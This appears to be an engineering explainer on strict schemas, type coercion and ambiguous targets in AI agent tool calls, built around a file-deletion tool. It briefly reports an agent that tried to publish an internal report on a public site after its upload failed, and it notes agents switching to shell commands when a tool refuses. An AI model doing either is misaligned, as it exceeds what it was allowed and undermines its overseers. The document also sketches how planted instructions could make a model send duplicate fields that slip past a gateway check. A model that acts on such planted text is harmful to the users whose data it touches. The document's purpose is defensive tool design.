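# Strict input schemas and rejection of ambiguous targets in AI agent tool calls

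## From a model's text to an action on a file

A language model produces text, so it cannot open a file, query a database or send an email by itself. To let it do such things, developers put a program around it, called a harness, and give the harness a set of tools, which are functions it can run. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and gives the values to run it with, called arguments. A model that works by making repeated tool calls is an AI agent. Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the shape of their inputs, the model chooses when to call them, and other software carries them out.

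The software that carries out a tool call receives text from a model, and that text is usually correct but occasionally slightly wrong. The call may contain a field that the tool does not have, a number spelled out as a word, or a file name that matches two files. The software can either guess what was meant or refuse the call. Strict input schemas and the rejection of ambiguous targets are two ways of refusing. An input schema is a machine-readable description of the arguments a tool accepts, and when it is strict, the software rejects any call that does not match it. A target is the file, directory or record that the call will act on, and it is ambiguous when the name in the call could refer to more than one of them.

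There are many tools that a model could call incorrectly. Applications offer many of them to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The announcement of the standard's July 2026 version reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

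### A tool that deletes files

The example throughout is a small tool called `delete_files`. It belongs to a developer, Ana, whose agent has `/home/ana/project` as its workspace, the directory tree in which it may work. The tool is defined in JSON, a plain-text data format. A JSON object is a set of named fields between braces, and each field's value is a string in quotation marks, a number, `true`, `false`, `null`, a list or another object. JSON Schema is a vocabulary, also written in JSON, for stating which fields and values such an object may have.

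```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "description": "Delete a file or directory.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "File or directory to delete"
      },
      "recursive": {
        "type": "boolean",
        "default": false,
        "description": "Also delete everything inside a directory"
      },
      "dry_run": {
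        "type": "boolean",
        "default": false,
        "description": "If true, only list the files"
      },
      "max_files": {
        "type": "integer",
        "description": "Delete nothing if there are more files than this"
      }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The schema itself is the part under `inputSchema`. Only `path` is required. In JSON Schema, a `default` documents a value, but a standard validator does not fill it in when the field is missing, so the tool's own code has to treat an absent `dry_run` as false. A call that leaves out `dry_run` is therefore a request for a real deletion.

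Now suppose that Ana asks the agent to clear out the build cache. A correct first call would be this one:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "build/cache",
    "recursive": true,
    "dry_run": true,
    "max_files": 200
  }
}
```

### From the schema to the disk and back

Before the model can write a tool call, the harness has to tell it about the tool. Under MCP, the harness sends a `tools/list` request to the server, the program that offers the tool, and the server returns each tool's name, description and schema. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current text of this part of the standard, sets out the format. The harness passes the definitions to the model provider, whose software combines them with the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far into one long prompt. The model never sees the tool's code, so if `delete_files`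 handles hidden files in an unusual way, the model can't take that into account unless the description mentions it or an earlier result revealed it.

The model then writes the call as it writes everything else, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out that tool calls are text with special markers around it. The model produces them because its training included many examples of the format. The schema does not restrict what the model writes unless the developer has switched on strict mode, a provider's setting that keeps the model from writing arguments outside the schema.

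The model's output is still only text. The harness parses it into a data structure, which fails if, say, a closing brace is missing. The harness then validates the structure against the schema, checking that `path` is present and is a string, and that `max_files` is a whole number. With MCP, the tool may be in a separate server, and the standard requires that server to validate all tool inputs. Many harnesses also pause at this point to ask a person to approve the call.

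The tool has not accessed the disk yet. `build/cache` is a relative path, which starts from the program's working directory. The operating system records this directory separately for every running program. An absolute path, such as `/home/ana/project/build/cache`, starts from the root of the file system, written `/`. If the tool runs in `/home/ana/project`, the call refers to the project's cache. If the tool's server was started one level up, in `/home/ana`, the same call refers to `/home/ana/build/cache`, which may not exist or may belong to something else.

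A symbolic link is a file-system entry that holds another path. When a program opens the entry, the operating system goes to that other path instead. If `build/cache` were a link to `/srv/shared/cache`, a directory that Ana's whole team uses, the path in the call would appear to be inside the workspace, but the files would be outside it. Working out which object on disk a path leads to is called resolving the target, and neither the parser nor the schema validator does it.

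In Ana's case the cache is an ordinary directory with 143 files. Because `dry_run` is true, the tool lists them and stops. The harness sends the list to the model as the result of the call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the format for Claude, in which every call has an identifier, the result repeats it, and a field called `is_error` marks a failure. If the list contains only cache files, the model can repeat the call with `dry_run` set to false, and the tool deletes them. The harness repeats this loop as long as the model's responses end in tool calls.

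Errors return along the same route if the developers have set things up well. MCP distinguishes protocol errors, such as a call to a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, which the harness should pass to the model so that it can try again. It was initially unclear which category covered invalid arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal that settled the matter, describes a flight-booking tool that reported a past date as a protocol error. The client software caught the message, so the model never received it. According to the proposal, the code editor Cursor would typically send a date in 2024 and then repeat the same failing call three times. The current standard classes input validation errors as tool execution errors.

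### Four questions about a call

A tool call can go wrong in several unrelated ways, and people who describe a call as "valid" often mean only that it has avoided one of them. Four questions distinguish these cases.

| Question | Arguments that fail it | What can check it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the call fit the schema? | `{"path": "build/cache", "max_files": "lots"}` | A validator, from the text alone |
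| Can it run? | `{"path": "biuld/cache"}`, where no such directory exists | The tool, by looking at the disk |
| Does it name exactly one permitted target? | `{"path": "../client-site", "recursive": true}` | The tool, if somebody has written down what it may touch |
| Is it what the user wanted? | `{"path": "src", "recursive": true}`, after a request to clear the cache | A person; a second model can estimate it |

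A schema can check only some of a tool's rules. It can require that a date have the right format, but not that the date be in the future, because that depends on the current day. The flight-booking tool needs a few lines of ordinary code for that rule. Whether a call can run can also change from one moment to the next, since the directory may exist when the tool checks for it and be gone a second later.

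Ana's operating system would allow the third call in the table. The agent runs under her user account, which may delete anything she owns, and she owns `../client-site`, the directory next to the workspace (the two dots mean "one level up"). The call also fits the schema, so it would run even though its target is outside the workspace. Surapani and colleagues argue more generally that a valid credential is not enough, and that the software should decide at each call whether that particular action is within what the user delegated. Software can apply such a rule once a person has stated it.

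Validation does not settle the fourth question. A request to delete `src`, where a project usually keeps its source code, is well-formed and executable and has a single target inside the workspace, so it is wrong only because Ana asked for something else.

Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, tried to measure how much improving schemas helps with this last kind of error. They similarly distinguish calls that violate the tool's input contract, calls that fit it but fail when run, and calls that fit it but are useless for the task. Their agent had to diagnose faults in a simulated software system within 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. They compared tool descriptions in prose, in JSON Schema, and in JSON Schema with detailed error messages, all generated from the same source so that none contained more information than another. To detect useless calls automatically, they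 relied on a list of sensible call sequences for each task. Such a list is possible when the experimenter knows the answer in advance, but Ana's harness doesn't have one.

The schemas reduced contract violations but not the useless calls, as one would expect from a check that covers only format. The agent failed every task under all three conditions. The pilot tested only Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model with half a billion parameters, so the results cannot show whether schemas would help a more capable model complete more tasks.

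### A caller that nobody watches closely

People and scripts have been making mistakes when calling functions that delete files for decades. Agents differ from these callers mainly in making more calls. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100. A typical session had about four prompts, or some forty actions, including file reads, edits and commands. Users whom the analysis rated as experts got 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices.

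Few people read forty permission requests carefully. The MCP standard recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and Claude Code long had a permission prompt for that purpose. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of those prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence that users read carelessly. Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, a model that judges each call before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

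Anthropic published those numbers to justify replacing the prompts with the classifier, and the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. People guarding their own repositories might do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better before anyone could rely on the prompt to check where a path leads.

Many users let agents act without approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among those with 750 sessions behind them. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they were still watching its work. That helps with a bad refactoring but does little about a deletion that has already run. Data from Anthropic's public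 API is somewhat more reassuring, since 73% of the sampled tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. However, Claude made that judgement from limited context, and being involved "in some way" can mean much less than reading the call.

An agent also differs from a conventional script in how it recovers from errors. A script that sends a bad argument will keep failing until a programmer repairs it, but an agent can read the error message and write a better call, usually without human help. According to Anthropic, Claude usually makes two or three corrected attempts before it gives up and apologises. If `delete_files` rejects `"max_files": "lots"` and states that it needs an integer, the refusal adds only one more round trip. If it ignores the value and deletes the files, the model receives a report of success and has no error to correct.

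An agent can also respond to an error by trying another way to complete the task. Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier denied that call and prompted the user for the next step.

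## Unknown fields in a tool call

Suppose that the model makes a small slip when Ana asks it to clear the build cache, and writes `dryRun` where the schema of `delete_files` has `dry_run`:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "build/cache",
    "recursive": true,
    "dryRun": true,
    "max_files": 200
  }
}
```

It is easy to write `dryRun` instead of `dry_run`, and the Kubernetes API, for example, spells its own preview option `dryRun`. Models also invent fields, as Ronacher reports of newer Claude models. JSON names are exact strings, so `dryRun` does not match `dry_run`, and the call contains a field that the tool does not have. The software that receives the call can ignore the field, pass it on to the tool's code, or reject the call.

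If the software ignores the field, it runs the tool with the remaining arguments. These don't include any form of `dry_run`, so the call is now a real deletion. The 143 files in the cache are under the limit of 200, so the tool deletes them all. Instead of the intended preview, the model receives a report that the files are gone. A build cache is easy to rebuild, but the preview would also have revealed a wrong path.

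Passing the field on usually has the same result. The tool's code looks for `dry_run`, doesn't find it, and deletes the files. Some code does reject the unknown field at this late stage. For example, a Python function with a fixed list of named arguments raises an error if it gets another one. But if the tool forwards its arguments to a second program, the unknown field may have an effect there. If the model had invented `force: true` and that program had an option called `force`, the call would have used an option that Ana never offered. Bernstein's *Strict structured-output schemas*, a documentation page from an agent project, describes a similar problem with stored data, where invented keys end up in saved records and break the programs that read them later.

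If the software rejects the call, nothing on the disk changes. The model receives an error that names `dryRun`, and it can send the call again with the right spelling.

Misspelling a field name is most dangerous when the field is optional and restricts what the tool does, as `dry_run` and `max_files` do. If the model writes `pth` for `path`, a validator will reject the call because a required field is missing. If it writes `Recursive` for `recursive` and the software ignores the unknown field, the tool does less than requested. Ana could make `dry_run` default to true, so that the same misspelling would produce a preview. That would be a good change, but a call with `maxFiles: 200` would still run without a limit.

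### Closing a schema

By default, a JSON Schema accepts fields it doesn't list. According to *object*, a page of the JSON Schema standard's own guide, the `properties` keyword checks only the fields it lists, so the `delete_files` schema accepts the call above. To reject it, Ana has to add `"additionalProperties": false`. `additionalProperties` can also hold a schema, for example to allow extra fields only if their values are strings.

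The keyword closes only the object in which it appears. Suppose Ana tidies up her tool by moving the options into an object of their own:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": { "type": "string" },
    "options": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "recursive": { "type": "boolean" },
        "dry_run": { "type": "boolean" }
      }
    }
  },
  "required": ["path"],
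  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

This schema accepts `{"path": "build/cache", "options": {"recursive": true, "dryRun": true}}` because its last line forbids unknown fields only next to `path` and `options`. The inner object needs its own `additionalProperties: false`. Helper functions can also leave inner objects open. LangChain's *interopZodObjectStrict* documents a function that makes an object schema strict, but by default it closes only the outermost object. Bernstein closes every object in its schemas and has a function that checks that a schema accepts no undeclared keys, which should catch any inner object left open by mistake.

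`additionalProperties` also causes trouble when developers combine schemas. Developers use `allOf`, which requires data to satisfy every schema in a list, to reuse a common part. JSON Schema's *Extending Closed Schemas* gives the example of a closed schema for a street address, which another schema extends with a required field called `type`. `additionalProperties` recognises only the fields declared alongside it, so an address with a `type` violates the closed schema. An address without one violates the extension, so no address can pass. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Ajv, a JSON Schema validator for JavaScript, describes the same problem with properties declared inside `oneOf`, which requires data to match exactly one schema in a list.

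The quickest fix is to delete the `additionalProperties` line, which leaves the schema open again. A better one is to move the line to the outer schema and list all the field names there a second time. Since the 2019-09 version of JSON Schema there has also been a keyword for this purpose, `unevaluatedProperties`. The validator collects the fields that any part of the schema has successfully checked, including the parts inside `allOf`, and then rejects the rest. Ana could use it to share her safety options among several tools:

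```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "allOf": [
    {
      "properties": {
        "dry_run": { "type": "boolean" },
        "max_files": { "type": "integer" }
      }
    }
  ],
  "properties": {
    "path": { "type": "string" },
    "recursive": { "type": "boolean" }
  },
  "required": ["path"],
  "unevaluatedProperties": false
}
```

This version accepts `dry_run` and rejects `dryRun`, but another setting in the schema can accidentally disable that rejection. A test case in the Go programming language's source code has a schema with `"additionalProperties": true` directly above `"unevaluatedProperties": false`, and the expected result is that an unknown field passes. `additionalProperties` counts as a successful check of every extra field, which leaves none for `unevaluatedProperties` to reject.

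Developers of MCP tools have only recently been able to rely on these keywords. Input schemas could previously contain only `type`, `properties` and `required`, which ruled out `allOf` and `oneOf`, according to the Model Context Protocol proposal that extended the standard's schema support. The July 2026 version of the standard allows the full 2020-12 vocabulary. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) gives the example of a bank's transfer tool, where `oneOf` separates internal transfers from international wires and `unevaluatedProperties: false` rejects any undeclared fields.

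### What the common validators do

A closed schema helps only if the software enforces it. Most developers leave enforcement to a library, and popular libraries handle unknown fields differently.

Pydantic's *Configuration* describes the `extra` setting, which controls how the Python library handles unknown fields. The default is `ignore`. With `forbid`, the library raises an error that names the field, and with `allow` it keeps the field. A program can override the setting for a single validation, so a harness could be strict about tool calls without changing the rest of an application. Zod's *JSON Schema* explains that in Zod, a TypeScript library, an ordinary object schema removes unknown fields, and a developer must use `strictObject` to get an error instead. Ajv checks data against a JSON Schema directly, so the schema determines whether unknown fields are accepted.

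| Library | Default treatment of `dryRun` | How to reject it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pydantic | Ignores it | `extra='forbid'` |
| Zod | Removes it | `z.strictObject()` |
| Ajv | Accepts it and leaves it in the data, unless the schema is closed | `additionalProperties: false`, with `removeAdditional` off |

Ajv's `removeAdditional` option is off by default. When a developer sets it to `true`, Ajv deletes exactly the fields that `additionalProperties: false` would have rejected, and the call passes. Ana's closed schema would then turn her preview into a deletion again. In the worked example in Ajv's *Modifying data during validation*, the option removes an unknown field from a closed outer object but leaves another in an inner object that isn't closed. The same page has a schema meant to accept either a text field `foo` or a number field `bar`. With the option on, the schema rejects `{"bar":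 1}` because Ajv deletes `bar` while testing the `foo` alternative, before it tests the `bar` alternative.

Ajv's strict mode, which is on by default, checks schemas for mistakes and has no effect on which data passes, so the word "strict" is also not a reliable sign that a validator rejects unknown fields.

When Zod converts an ordinary object schema to JSON Schema, it writes `additionalProperties: false`, even though its own validator silently removes unknown fields instead of rejecting them. Zod's documentation calls this an accurate representation, but it is accurate only for the output of validation, which never contains extra fields. A server may therefore give a model a tool definition that forbids `dryRun`, then silently drop the field if the model sends it. A developer can ask Zod to describe the input instead, in which case it omits the line. npm's *zod to json schema*, the page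 for a separate converter, describes the same mismatch and an option for handling it.

That matters for MCP because the official TypeScript kit relies on Zod. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation for the kit's second version, a developer writes one Zod schema, and the kit uses it to produce both the definition for the model and the check that runs before the tool's code. The examples all use ordinary object schemas, so unless the kit changes Zod's behaviour, a developer who copies them will get a tool that ignores misspelled options. In August 2025, the contributor abloomston (2025) complained that the kit silently dropped misspelled parameter names and that tools then ran with missing data. The proposed remedy was a `strict` option for each tool, off by default so that existing code would keep working.

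Kits for other languages behave differently. The developers of Go wrote a prototype MCP kit that generates closed schemas by default, and its tests check that an extra property causes an "unknown field" error. The official Go kit grew out of that prototype but has since diverged from it, so these tests don't prove how the official kit behaves. For an unofficial Go kit, mohit-gupta-glean (2025) proposed a setting that would let developers close their schemas. Ana's tool might therefore delete the cache if she writes it with one kit and reject the call if she uses another. She can check by sending the tool a harmless call with an invented field, then repeating the test for each nested object.

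The wording of the error also matters because the model uses it to correct the call. Older versions of Zod reported only the first problem when a strict object had both an unknown field and a bad value, so a model could fix one mistake and then run into the other. In *Zod 4.5*, McDonnell announced that Zod now reports both.

### The same field twice

A closed schema offers no protection against a call like this one, because all of its field names are legitimate:

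```json
{
  "path": "build/cache",
  "recursive": true,
  "dry_run": true,
  "dry_run": false
}
```

The JSON standard, RFC 8259, recommends but does not require unique names within an object, and parsers handle repeated names differently. The built-in parsers of Python and JavaScript keep the last value, others keep the first, and some report an error. A schema validator normally works on the parsed data, which keeps only one value, so no schema keyword can detect the repetition.

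When a call repeats a field, the result is consistent if only one parser reads it, but the repetition is dangerous if one program checks the call and another runs it. Caldeira describes a gateway, a program between the agent and the tool server that can apply rules to the argument fields. If the gateway's parser keeps the first value, the tool's parser keeps the last, and the gateway forwards the original text, then the gateway approves a preview and the tool performs a deletion. Two values for `path` would be worse, since the gateway could approve deleting the cache and the tool could delete `src`.

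The database CouchDB had a flaw of this kind until its developers fixed it in 2017. If a new user's record contained two `roles` fields, the JavaScript code that checked that users did not give themselves special roles read the last one, while the Erlang code that enforced permissions read the first. An attacker could become an administrator by putting the administrator role in the first field and an empty list in the second.

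A model probably won't often repeat a field by accident, but someone who plants instructions in a document the agent reads might get the model to do so. The safest arrangement is to parse the call once and give every later program the parsed result, or new text generated from it. The parser can also reject repeated names. Python's standard parser doesn't do this by default, but it can pass all the name-value pairs to a function that raises an error if a name occurs twice.

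### The case for open schemas

A reasonable argument for ignoring unknown fields is that it can let a newer client work with an older server. The two are rarely updated on the same day, so the client will sometimes send a field that the server does not have. ihrpr (2025) made this argument in a proposed change to the TypeScript kit that would strip unknown fields. ihrpr argued that MCP is extensible, so servers can add their own fields, and strict schemas would cause an error whenever one did.

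ihrpr was writing about the protocol's messages in general, but tool arguments can run into the same difficulty. n8n is a program for automating workflows, and its MCP client adds metadata of its own to the arguments. In a thread on its forum, *Question about the behavior of MCP Client Tool (HTTP Streaming)*, users describe how this breaks servers that check their parameters strictly, even when the model has written a correct call. One reply says that no setting turns the extra fields off. The user with the problem ended up declaring them as parameters of the tool.

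Compatibility is a weaker reason for accepting unknown fields when the model writes the arguments, because it writes them from the server's own schema. The two should match unless the harness is using an outdated copy, and if they don't, ignoring the difference may be wrong. Suppose Ana's next version of `delete_files` adds a field called `exclude` for files that the tool should keep. A harness with the new definition sends a call to a server still running the old code. With an open schema, the call succeeds and the server deletes the files that the model listed under `exclude`. The server can't tell whether an unknown field is something it can safely ignore, such as a tracking number, or a restriction on what it deletes.

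The sender knows which fields can be ignored, and it can put them in an agreed place. MCP has a field for this called `_meta`, which Go's code for the protocol describes as reserved for additional metadata. Since July 2026, clients have also used it to send the protocol version and their capabilities with each request. If n8n put its metadata there, servers could still reject unknown arguments. Another convention is to accept any field whose name starts with `x-`. The OpenAPI Initiative's *Extension Field Registry* has an example schema that combines this rule with the fields of an invoice.

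A field like `exclude` needs a different solution, because the server must not ignore it. Ana could publish the new version as a separate tool, `delete_files_v2`, with its own closed schema. An older server has no tool of that name, so it would return an error. However, she would have to maintain two versions for a while, and the model's context would include more tool definitions.

Developers could also reject unknown fields only in tools that can do damage. The TypeScript kit's documentation includes a tool that searches a product catalogue and returns up to ten results unless the call sets a `limit`. If the model writes `max_results: 3` and the server ignores it, the search may return up to ten products instead of three, and the server could mention the ignored field in its reply. With `delete_files`, that notice would arrive after the files were deleted. Developers can label MCP tools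 as read-only or destructive, and could use those labels to decide which tools should be strict. They would still have to set each tool's strictness themselves because, according to the MCP documentation, the labels never change how the kit runs a tool.

The measured benefit of checking arguments is small on average. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which a model can rehearse its tool calls before making them for real. The simulator rejects unsupported arguments, missing fields and wrong types, and a second model looks for values that make no sense. Removing all of these checks lowered accuracy by only 1.5%. But this figure does not isolate unknown fields, and an accuracy score counts a lost directory and a failed weather lookup equally. Avoiding even a rare mistake is worth one extra round trip when a tool deletes files, sends messages or moves money. Strictness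 hardly matters for a search tool, but closing the schema there too saves the developer from deciding which tools are harmless.

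## Type conversions that change what a call means

A call with correct field names can still contain a value of the wrong type. Here the model has put quotation marks around two values that should not have them:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_files",
  "arguments": {
    "path": "build/cache",
    "recursive": true,
    "dry_run": "true",
    "max_files": "200"
  }
}
```

The schema requires a boolean and an integer, but the call contains two strings. A plain JSON Schema validator rejects it. Many programs instead convert such values to the expected type, which is called coercion. This practice comes from web development. Pydantic's *Strict Mode* mentions URL parameters, HTTP headers and environment variables as places where conversion is useful. These all arrive as text, even when they represent numbers or booleans. JSON has number and boolean types, so a model that sends `"200"` could have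 sent `200`.

Reading `"200"` as 200 does no damage, but some equally common conversions turn a request into a different one.

### A test for harmless conversion

A conversion is harmless if the value has only one possible reading in the field's type, the conversion produces that reading, and the result can be converted back without loss. Pydantic (2022) announced a very similar rule for version 2 of its library, which would convert a value only if it had a single, intuitive counterpart in the field's type and no data was lost. Under that rule, `123.0` becomes the integer 123, but `123.1` causes an error. A date field accepts a timestamp at midnight but rejects one at noon, because dropping the time would lose information.

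| Value sent | Result | Only one reading? | Reversible? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `"10"` for a count | `10` | Yes | Yes |
| `"false"` for a boolean, by truth value | `true` | Yes, but the result is the opposite | No, `"true"` gives the same result |
| `null` for a number or a text | `0` or `""` | No | No, a real `0` or `""` looks the same |
| `9007199254740993` for a record number | `9007199254740992` | Yes, but the result is another number | No |
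| `"007"` for an identifier | `7` | Yes | No, `7` converts back to `"7"` |
| `"03/04/2026"` for a date | 3 April or 4 March | No | Yes, in either format |
| `"keep.db,index.db"` for a list | One item or two | No | Yes, either way |

Only the first conversion passes. The second fails because Python and JavaScript convert every non-empty string to true, including `"false"`.

Double precision, the usual format for storing numbers, has room for 53 binary digits. Just above 2 to the power of 53, which is 9007199254740992, it can hold only even integers, so 9007199254740993 rounds down to 9007199254740992. JavaScript's built-in parser stores every JSON number this way, so the rounding happens before any validator runs. If the number identifies a customer, the call now refers to another customer's record. According to Zod's *Defining schemas*, its integer type accepts only the "safe" range, which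 ends just below 2 to the power of 53, so it would reject the rounded number. Its ordinary number type accepts any finite number. The simplest protection is to declare long identifiers as strings.

`"007"` and the date show why the test needs both conditions. A program can convert the date to 4 March and back to exactly the same text, and still have the wrong day. As a number, `"007"` can only be seven, but the conversion drops the zeros, which may distinguish one customer from another. In `max_files` the zeros would mean nothing, so whether a conversion is harmless depends on what the field is for as well as on its type, and a validation library checks only the type.

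Converting a string to a list can cause a tool to delete files it should keep. Suppose `delete_files` has an `exclude` field, a list of files to keep, and the model sends `"keep.db,index.db"`. A converter that wraps the string in a list produces one item, which matches no file, so the tool deletes both databases. Splitting at the comma would protect them, but it would also split a file name that contains a comma.

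### Two calls to delete_files

If no validator stops the call first, the effect of `"dry_run": "true"` depends on how Ana's code checks the value. If she wrote `if dry_run is True` in Python, the string is not the value `True`, so the tool skips the preview and deletes the files. If she wrote `if dry_run`, any non-empty string gives a preview, so the first call works as intended. But when the model then sends `"dry_run": "false"` to delete the listed files, it gets the same preview again.

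That error is relatively safe, although an agent that cannot get the tool to delete anything may try a shell command instead. The same conversion is dangerous with `"recursive": "false"`, because the tool then deletes everything inside a directory even though the model asked it not to.

Conversion can also happen outside the validator and the tool, when data is written out as JSON. Uzlopak (2023), in *TypeCoercion like ajv*, reported that a JavaScript library for this purpose turned the string `"false"` into `true` in a boolean field. A gateway that used such a library to forward calls could reverse an option even if the model and the tool interpreted the original value the same way.

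The other case is `"max_files": null`. A converter turns the null into 0, and Ana's code contains this check:

```python
if max_files and count > max_files:
    raise ValueError("too many files")
```

Python treats 0 as false, so a limit of 0 switches the check off. If the path is wrong and leads to 40,000 files, the tool deletes all of them. If Ana had left out `max_files and`, the same 0 would have blocked the deletion of even one file. The 0 may have stood for no limit, the tool's normal limit, or a value the model could not determine. The call doesn't show which of these applies, or even that the value was in doubt.

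Adding `"minimum": 1` to the schema prevents this. Ajv's *Type coercion rules* state that validation continues with the other keywords after a conversion, so Ajv would turn the null into 0 and then reject the 0. If Ana wants to allow unlimited deletions, she should add a separate, explicit option for them.

### Missing, null and empty

JSON can express the absence of a value in several ways. The model can omit the field, which leaves it unspecified. It can write `null`, which is an explicit value. It can also write `""`, which is an ordinary string with no characters.

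A recursive delete with `"path": ""` would delete the whole project, because Python's standard function for joining paths returns the project directory itself when given `/home/ana/project` and an empty string. A call with `"path": null` would do the same if a converter had turned the null into an empty string, as Ajv's does when conversion is on. Zod's converter turns null into the string `"null"`, so the tool looks for a file of that name. `"minLength": 1` rejects the empty string, including one that came from a null.

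Developers can specify whether a field may be missing, null, or either, but libraries have not always made this easy. Pydantic admitted in 2022 to having had a "somewhat confused idea" of the difference between missing and null. In Pydantic's second version, `max_files: int | None` means that the call must include the field but may set it to null, and adding `= None` lets the call omit it. Zod has a separate marker for each of the three cases.

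Default values can also hide the difference between a missing field and one the caller set. Most validators ignore the `default` keyword, but Ajv's `useDefaults` option copies the default into the data when a field is missing, even if the field is required. If Ana makes `dry_run` required but forgets to remove `"default": false` from the schema, a call without `dry_run` passes validation and deletes the files. With the option set to `"empty"`, Ajv also treats null and the empty string as missing and replaces them with the default.

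Zod's `catch` method replaces any invalid value with a fallback. If the schema for `max_files` is `z.int().catch(1000)`, a call that passes `"lots"` produces no error, and the tool runs with a limit of 1,000 that neither the model nor the user chose.

Fields that decide what a tool destroys, or how much, should therefore be required and have no default:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
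    "path": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
    "recursive": { "type": "boolean" },
    "dry_run": { "type": "boolean" },
    "max_files": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1 }
  },
  "required": ["path", "recursive", "dry_run", "max_files"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

If the model now omits `dry_run`, the call returns an error instead of deleting anything. Every accepted call also includes every setting explicitly, so a person reading the approval prompt or the log does not need to know the tool's defaults.

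Requiring a value does not ensure that the model chooses it carefully. A model that has to supply `max_files` might write 1000000 every time, but that number is visible, and Ana can then add a `maximum`. Defaulting `dry_run` to true is still a reasonable alternative, but some fields have no safe default, such as the recipient of a payment or the database that a command will erase.

### What the validators convert

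Of the three libraries, only Pydantic converts types by default. Developers can switch from this default, called lax mode, to strict mode for a single field, a whole model or a single validation. Ajv converts types only when its `coerceTypes` option is on, and Zod only where the developer has written `z.coerce`. The table combines the rules in Pydantic's *Conversion Table* and the Ajv and Zod documentation with the ordinary behaviour of Python and JavaScript.

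| Value and expected type | Pydantic, lax | Pydantic, strict | Ajv, `coerceTypes` | Zod, `z.coerce` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `"10"`, integer | `10` | Error | `10` | `10` |
| `"false"`, boolean | `false` | Error | `false` | `true` |
| `null`, integer | Error | Error | `0` | `0` |
| `null`, boolean | Error | Error | `false` | `false` |
| `null`, string | Error | Error | `""` | `"null"` |
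| `9007199254740993`, integer | Kept exactly | Kept exactly | Already rounded by the parser | Already rounded by the parser |
| `"007"`, integer | `7` | Error | `7` | `7` |
| `"03/04/2026"`, date | Error | Error | No date type | 4 March in the common JavaScript engines |
| `"keep.db,index.db"`, list | Error | Error | A list of one item, if set to `"array"` | No conversion for lists, so an error |

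The row for a null boolean is the most worrying for tool calls, because both JavaScript libraries turn `"dry_run": null` into false, which for Ana's tool means a real deletion. Zod's converters call JavaScript's own functions and so follow the language's rules, and Zod's documentation warns developers that the boolean conversion may surprise them. For booleans sent as text, Zod offers a separate function, `stringbool`, which accepts a fixed list of words such as "true", "yes", "off" and "disabled" and rejects everything else.

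Lax Pydantic comes closest to meeting the test for harmless conversion, but it doesn't always meet it. It accepts `true` for an integer, so `"max_files": true` becomes a limit of one file. Pydantic's *Standard Library Types* says that a date and time field also accepts numbers, which it reads as seconds or milliseconds since the start of 1970. If a model writes 4 March 2026 as the number `20260304`, the field reads it as a time in August 1970. The 2022 announcement ruled out converting raw bytes to an integer because there were two ways to read them, but the current version does convert them.

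Ajv's developers call its type conversions reversible, but only in the sense that Ajv can convert in both directions. It can turn `null` into 0 and 0 into `null`, but it also turns `false` into 0, so the 0 alone doesn't show which value the model sent. Ajv needs conversions in both directions because it may convert the same value several times while testing alternative parts of a schema. It doesn't undo a conversion when an alternative fails, so the final value can have a different type from the one that passed.

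The order in which a schema lists types can change the result of a conversion. Suppose Ana allows `max_files` to be an integer or null, and the model sends `false`, perhaps to turn the limit off. Ajv tries converting the value to each permitted type in order, so `false` becomes 0 with `["integer", "null"]` and null with `["null", "integer"]`.

Pydantic's strict mode prevents nearly all of these conversions, but it has two exceptions to watch for. Setting `strict=True` on a list field applies to the list but not to its items, so a list of integers still accepts `"1"`. Strict mode can also reject correct dates. Because JSON has no date type, strict mode accepts `"2000-01-01"` when Pydantic parses the JSON text itself, but rejects the same date if the harness parses the text first and passes Pydantic the resulting Python data. A developer who gets this error should pass Pydantic the original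 text or relax that one field, rather than turn strict mode off for the whole tool.

### Misspelt choices

Many fields accept only a few fixed values, which JSON Schema lists under the keyword `enum`. Suppose a tool resets a database, and its `environment` field allows `preprod`, `prod-eu` and `prod-us`. The model sends `"prod"`. Some harnesses correct near misses like this by choosing the permitted value that requires the fewest characters to be added, removed or changed. Here all three values are three characters away, so a harness that takes the first in the list resets the test system. If someone reorders the list so that a production value comes first, the same call resets a database with real customers.

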